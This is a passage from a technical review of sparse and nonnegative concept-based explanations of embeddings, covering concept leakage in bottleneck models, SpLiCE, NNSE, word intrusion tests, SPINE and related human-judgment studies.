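With about five concepts per decision, M-CBM loses between 3 and 7 points compared with the original classifier. LF-CBM loses far more with so few concepts, but narrows the gap considerably when it can use more. A comparison that ignored sparsity would therefore have hidden most of the difference between the two methods. Some of LF-CBM's gain from using more concepts could also come from leakage.

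To measure leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words on CUB. M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, and similarly accurate with either from about 10 upwards. A model that uses 16 or 32 concepts per decision on CUB might still be readable, but its accuracy would be little evidence of whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Whether they do would need a separate check.

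Sparsity does not help if the concept labels reveal the class. VLG-CBM, another method, assigns concepts to classes in advance and looks for each concept only in images of those classes. If "long beak" is assigned only to pelicans, learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to detect pelicans, and any other word would work as well. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original classifier's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5. Its accuracy dropped substantially when De Santis and colleagues had it look for every concept in every image.

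They conclude that controlling NCC limits leakage without eliminating it, since models that use random words as concepts still do much better than chance. NCC also doesn't account for how the concept scores are computed. The final decision may depend on only five concepts, but the network that computes their scores remains opaque and may rely on something other than what the concepts' names describe.

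### Decomposition with almost no loss of accuracy

Gong and colleagues come closest to matching the original embeddings on classification tasks. Their method, PCBM-ReD, combines a learned dictionary with text atoms. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns in CLIP's image embeddings. Language models then describe the images that activate each pattern most, propose concepts from the descriptions, and give low scores to concepts that are not visible or only describe the background.

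The method then builds a dictionary from the text embeddings of the remaining concepts. At each step, it adds the concept that most reduces the reconstruction error over a sample of images, skipping any concept that is a weighted sum of those already selected. An embedding therefore has at most one exact code, even without a sparsity constraint, whereas SpLiCE's large vocabulary allows infinitely many.

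For each image, orthogonal matching pursuit or a similar algorithm computes a sparse code. The method discards the residual and trains a linear classifier on the reconstruction. If the classifier's weights are W, the class scores are

Wᵀ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) + b = w₁(Wᵀc₁) + w₂(Wᵀc₂) + … + b,

so each concept makes a separate contribution to every class.

With ViT-L/14, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 percent on 11 datasets, compared with 87.38 percent for a linear probe on the full embeddings. The largest loss was 1.8 points, on skin tumours, and Gong and colleagues suspect this is because general language models lack the right terminology. In zero-shot classification, PCBM-ReD's reconstructions stayed within 0.3 points of CLIP on every dataset, while SpLiCE, using 20 to 35 atoms on a smaller CLIP model, lost up to 9 points.

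The article does not state how many weights are nonzero for each image, so it is hard to say how much sparsity the method gives up to reach this accuracy. Accuracy rises with the size of the dictionary and nearly levels off at 300 concepts, though 50 already give reasonable results. If most of the 300 were active in every code, the reconstruction would be close to the original for the same reason that SpLiCE's is with 512 atoms. The method also does not require weights to be positive, and orthogonal matching pursuit normally allows both signs.

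Leakage is a further concern. Gong and colleagues make the codes sparse but leave the final classifier dense. ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 entries, so 300 concepts is not far below half that number, the level at which random words have matched real ones. With a small dictionary, the concepts Gong and colleagues selected gave noticeably higher accuracy than a random selection from the same candidates, but the advantage shrank as the dictionary grew. Those candidates were all meaningful, so the comparison doesn't show what the names contribute. Repeating the experiment with random words, at several fixed numbers of active atoms, would show this.

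## Whether people find the constrained descriptions easier to read

Sparsity and nonnegativity are meant to make descriptions easier to understand, so their value depends partly on whether people find that they do. Most experiments on this question have tested the atoms of learned dictionaries rather than whole descriptions. A short list of positive weights is no help if nobody can tell what the atoms mean. This matters a great deal for methods that learn their atoms, but less for SpLiCE, whose atoms are English words.

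### Non-Negative Sparse Embedding

Murphy and colleagues call the method behind their word codes Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE). Its input is a table X with one row of 2,000 numbers for each of 35,560 words. The numbers summarise the word's grammatical relations in 16 billion words of web text and its occurrences in 10 million web documents, after singular value decomposition (SVD) has compressed both sets of counts. NNSE looks for a code Aᵢ for each word i and a dictionary D for all words that together minimise

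Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ ).

The weights in A must be nonnegative, but the atoms in D may have negative entries. NNSE's objective is close to SpLiCE's, except that NNSE also learns the dictionary. It also limits each atom's length to at most 1. Otherwise, one could halve all the weights and double all the atoms, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The problem is convex in either A or D when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

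Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD on five tests of word meaning, such as sorting nouns into categories and finding synonyms. NNSE did far worse than SVD when both had few dimensions, and caught up only at the 1,000 or more atoms that its word codes need. At their best, the two methods also predicted brain activity almost equally well in nine people who thought about the properties of 60 everyday things. The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly when the dictionary was large enough.

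### The word intrusion test

To find out whether the atoms made sense to people, Murphy and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for topic models. The researcher takes the five words with the largest weights on an atom and adds an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that atom's ranking that is in the top 10 percent for some other atom. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. In one set, the words were "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet". If the top words have nothing in common, people can only guess and will be right about 17 percent of the time.

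Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each set, and the majority answer counted. The table shows how often that answer was correct and how sparse the NNSE codes were on average.

| Number of atoms | Active atoms per word | Words per atom | Intruder found, NNSE | Intruder found, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 6,422 | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| 300 | 28.8 | 3,419 | 92.3% | 46.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 1,818 | 85.7% | 27.7% |

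NNSE's atoms were much easier to recognise at every dictionary size. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of 50 atoms has to mix several concepts in each atom, which would explain its lower score. But larger dictionaries made the codes longer. With 1,000 atoms, each atom covered fewer words than with 50, yet the average word's code used more than five times as many atoms. The intrusion test measures only whether single atoms make sense, so a code with 51 clear atoms can do well on it and still be tedious to read.

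People can also pass the test without relying on shared meaning. "Quickly" is the only adverb in the example above, so people could have picked it out even if the five nouns had been unrelated. And the test covers only an atom's top five words, while an atom in the largest NNSE dictionary has a nonzero weight for about 1,800.

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto standard for evaluating interpretability. In the usual version, judges have to pick an intruder even when the whole set of words looks random. The paper's version allows three answers for each word, so judges can also express doubt or indicate that no word stands out.

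NNSE imposes both sparsity and nonnegativity, while SVD imposes neither, so this comparison can't show which constraint made the atoms clearer. Other studies come closer to changing one constraint at a time.

### Sparse codes with signed weights

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned four sets of dense word embeddings into sparse ones with an ℓ1 penalty. More than 90 percent of the new weights were zero, and the rest could be positive or negative. The researchers tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set, using four top words and an intruder, so guessing would give 20 percent. Three judges found the intruder in 57 percent of cases on average with the dense embeddings and 71 percent with the sparse ones. (The text of the paper describes these figures as agreement between the judges, but its table lists them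 as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 percent.)

This suggests that sparsity can make atoms clearer even when negative weights are allowed. But the sparse codes were also 10 to 20 times as long as the original embeddings, and some of the improvement may come from this larger dictionary, which can give each concept its own atom. Faruqui and colleagues also built a nonnegative version but did not include it in the intrusion test, so the test does not show what nonnegativity adds to sparsity.

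Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, added an ℓ1 penalty to the training of CBOW, a model that learns word embeddings by predicting words from their neighbours. They also report that the resulting embeddings are easier to interpret, with fewer than 10 percent of their entries nonzero.

### Nonnegative codes without a sparsity penalty

*Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to testing nonnegativity by itself. Its method starts from Skip-Gram, which trains word embeddings so that words that occur near each other have a large inner product and randomly paired words have a small one. The method prohibits negative entries but does not penalise nonzero ones.

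Their simpler version sets an entry to zero whenever a training step would make it negative. The other version first reduces the size of the step, usually until fewer than five of the 300 entries would cross zero. On the intrusion test, ordinary Skip-Gram scored 32.6 percent, the simpler version 61.4 percent and the other version 94.8 percent. How they enforced the constraint thus mattered at least as much as the constraint itself. They also gave each word its own learning rate and a single embedding, where Skip-Gram uses two, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. Part of the gain over Skip-Gram may come from these changes.

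The resulting embeddings are probably sparse too, even without a penalty. Skip-Gram converts the inner product x of two words into a probability,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and training tries to make this probability small for random pairs. If no entry is negative, x cannot fall below zero, so the probability cannot fall below one half. It reaches one half only when the two words have no active dimension in common. Training therefore pushes unrelated words onto different dimensions, which requires many zeros. Luo and colleagues imposed only nonnegativity, but the clearer dimensions may still be due to sparsity.

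Another approach is to leave the signs free and see whether people can make sense of both ends of a dimension. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 512-dimensional word embeddings. ICA finds directions along which the distribution of words is as far from normal as possible. It allows both signs and has no sparsity penalty, but most words still ended up near zero on a typical component, with a small group far out on one side. ICA tends to find such sparse-looking components because their distributions are very different from a normal one.

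Musil and Mareček tested the two ends of each component separately. Annotators found the intruder in 42 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for the original dimensions and 20 percent for guessing. The components usually made sense at only one end. If annotators were always guessing at the other end, they must have found the intruder about 63 percent of the time at the readable end.

This result is some of the best evidence for nonnegative weights, because the signs were unconstrained and the meaning was still mostly at one end of each component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so one can flip it to make the readable end positive. Forbidding negative weights would then mainly remove the part that people can't interpret. But the result concerns lists of words at the end of a component, so it does not show how people understand a negative weight in the description of a particular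 word or image, where the weight might be correcting for another atom.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of nonnegativity. That would require people to read descriptions from two codes, one signed and one nonnegative, with the same number of atoms and the same number of active atoms per input.

### Two nonnegative methods with very different scores

Sparsity and nonnegativity together do not guarantee clear atoms. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GloVe and word2vec word embeddings, with 1,000 atoms and weights between 0 and 1. They compared it with a 1,000-atom version of the method of Faruqui and colleagues, which they describe as both sparse and nonnegative. The table shows how often people found the intruder among five words.

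| Starting embeddings | Unchanged | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

On GloVe, the older method did barely better than the dense embeddings, which were close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. The way the researchers chose settings favored SPINE. For SPINE, they selected the settings with the best automatic score for the coherence of top words, as long as the reconstruction error stayed below a limit. For the older method, they used the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word-similarity task.

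The two methods also define sparsity differently. An ℓ1 penalty depends on the sum of the weights, regardless of how they are spread over the atoms. If there are two atoms and every word has a weight of 1 on exactly one of them, the penalty is the same whether all words use the first atom or half of them use each, although only the second arrangement distinguishes between words. SPINE instead limits each atom's average weight across all words and pushes individual weights towards 0 or 1, so each atom has a high weight for only a limited share of words. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced these penalties with an ℓ1 penalty, the atoms were less coherent at the same reconstruction error.

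An atom that is active for few words is easier to name, but this doesn't ensure that each word has few active atoms. With weights close to 0 or 1, SPINE's target average weight of 0.15 allows about 150 active atoms per word, three times as many as NNSE uses. Dictionaries of 2,000 or more atoms were easier to interpret but did much worse on language tasks, while dictionaries of 500 were harder to interpret. In the extreme case, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, every word could have its own atom. Each code would be perfectly clear but contain nothing about how words relate to one another.

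Intrusion scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Dense embeddings scored 57 percent in the study by Faruqui and colleagues and between 23 and 26 percent in the later study by Subramanian and colleagues, though the chance level was the same. The earlier study tested only the dimensions with the highest variance, while the later one sampled from all of them.

### Automated scores

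Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers automate the test. Musil and Mareček used GPT-3.5 as the judge. It tended to choose words in certain positions, so they ran each set of words five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and required at least three correct answers. GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 467 of the 1,024 component ends, compared with 292 for the original word2vec dimensions. In a smaller trial, GPT-4 found 524 for the components and 273 for the original dimensions.

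Both language models ranked the two kinds of dimensions in the same order as people did, but the human annotators found only about 426 intruders for the ICA components, so GPT-4's score may overstate how readable they are to people. The word sets also differed, because the language models were given four words drawn at random from the top 20 at one end of a dimension, while people were given the top four.

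A simpler score, DistRatio, uses no judge at all. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023), which adopts it from Sun and colleagues, defines it for each dimension as

(average distance from the top words to the intruder) / (average distance among the top words),

and then averages over all dimensions. A value well above 1 means that the intruder stands apart. Distances between words usually come from an embedding, so the score mainly shows whether a dimension groups words that the embedding already places close together. People may not see what such words have in common.

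Automated scores could make it easy to compare many signed and nonnegative dictionaries at the same sparsity, though Zhu and colleagues did not use them for AbsTopK.

### Codes fitted to human judgments

Sparse, nonnegative codes have also been useful in psychology for studying which properties people use to compare things. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (2020), Hebart, Zheng and colleagues looked for a set of core dimensions behind these comparisons. In the basic task, participants see pictures of three objects and choose the odd one out. The researchers fit a code for each object to predict these choices.

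A code can predict which of three objects a person will pick as the odd one out. Suppose "apple" has weights of 0.8 on "red" and 0.9 on "food", "fire engine" has 0.9 on "red" and 1 on "vehicle", and "pear" has 0.9 on "food". To measure how similar two objects are, we multiply their weights on each dimension and add the results. This gives 0.81 for apple and pear, 0.72 for apple and fire engine, and 0 for pear and fire engine. Apple and pear are the most similar pair, so the fire engine should be the odd one out.

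If predictions depend only on these inner products, the constraints are essential for obtaining readable dimensions, because rotating the codes changes no prediction, just as rotating dense embeddings changes no cosine. For example, rotating two objects' codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Nonnegativity rules out the rotated version because it contains a negative weight. An ℓ1 penalty also disfavours it, because the absolute values of each object's weights now sum to 1.41 instead of 1. Both constraints favour the same axes here, so readable dimensions would not show which constraint was responsible.

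*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* fitted sparse, nonnegative codes to judgments about 1,854 kinds of object. The codes explained most of the variation in the judgments that any model could explain. The paper describes the dimensions as highly reproducible and interpretable, with meanings such as an object's category, function or appearance. A later version has 66 dimensions and uses 4.7 million judgments. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples of what the dimensions represent. It also uses CLIP to predict the 66 weights for new photographs, because the original code covers only one picture of each object and a code based on a red apple may not suit a green one.

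Related studies have moved beyond objects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 dimensions for 600 images of materials. Participants saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more similar to it. Chrome seemed similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when the alternative was tin. Varying the alternatives reveals properties that a single comparison would miss.

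Researchers can test whether these dimensions are readable by asking people to name them. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* showed participants up to 21 videos per dimension, arranged from "very typical" to "not typical at all". This scale suits a nonnegative weight because its low end means the dimension is absent, so only the high end needs a name.

*Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* used dimensions with two meaningful ends. Participants saw the ten most extreme objects from each end and suggested up to five labels for the difference between the ends. They therefore had to name a contrast, and a reader has to understand the same kind of contrast when a signed weight stands for a position between two poles. Researchers could test whether people agree more on the names of one-sided dimensions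 by using both procedures on the same objects, with one signed and one nonnegative code.

Even then, the results might not carry over to CLIP. Human choices reflect properties that people notice, so a code fitted to them is more likely to be easy to read than one fitted to a neural network's embeddings.

### SpLiCE's user study

Each atom in SpLiCE already has a name, so its coherence doesn't need testing. Names seem to help readers. The dimensions in *Word Equations* (2020) are labeled with words, and its intrusion test sometimes included the label as a hint. With the hint, people did significantly better than with a standard sparse code (p = 0.00055). Some of SpLiCE's readability may likewise come from its vocabulary rather than from the constraints on the weights.

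Bhalla and colleagues asked people to judge whole descriptions. Participants saw twenty randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly. For each photograph, they compared explanations from two methods, each made up of the six most important concepts. They rated how relevant the concepts were to the image and to the model's prediction, and how informative they were, on scales from 1 to 5.

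The study compared SpLiCE with label-free concept bottleneck models (LF-CBM) and with IP-OMP, the signed method by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Participants significantly preferred SpLiCE to each of the other methods for relevance to the image and informativeness (threshold p = 0.01), but Bhalla and colleagues do not claim a significant preference for relevance to the prediction. Their description of the study does not give the number of participants.

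People liked SpLiCE's descriptions, but the study did not test the effect of either constraint on its own. Every explanation contained six concepts, so participants never compared a short list with a long one. IP-OMP allows negative weights, but it also selects concepts with a different algorithm and from a vocabulary made for the classification task. SpLiCE's descriptions may be more specific to the picture because its vocabulary is large and general.

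The methods also have different purposes. LF-CBM and IP-OMP select concepts that help classify an image, whereas SpLiCE describes the image as a whole, so asking how relevant the concepts are to the image favours SpLiCE. This could also explain why its clearest advantages were in relevance and informativeness.

Ratings of this kind measure what people prefer, and a description can seem relevant and informative without helping anyone understand the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead had participants use the concepts to predict a classifier's output. Including only correctly classified images also made the task easier, because a good description of a zebra photograph will usually fit the prediction "zebra" too. When the model is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, a good description of the image may not fit the prediction.

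Bhalla and colleagues scored a signed version of SpLiCE against human captions but did not include it in their user study, where it would have been a suitable comparison for testing nonnegativity. A new study could show people descriptions from both versions, with the same number of concepts and the signs visible, and ask them to pick the matching photograph from several similar ones. If people chose correctly more often with the nonnegative descriptions, that would be direct evidence that the constraint helps readers.
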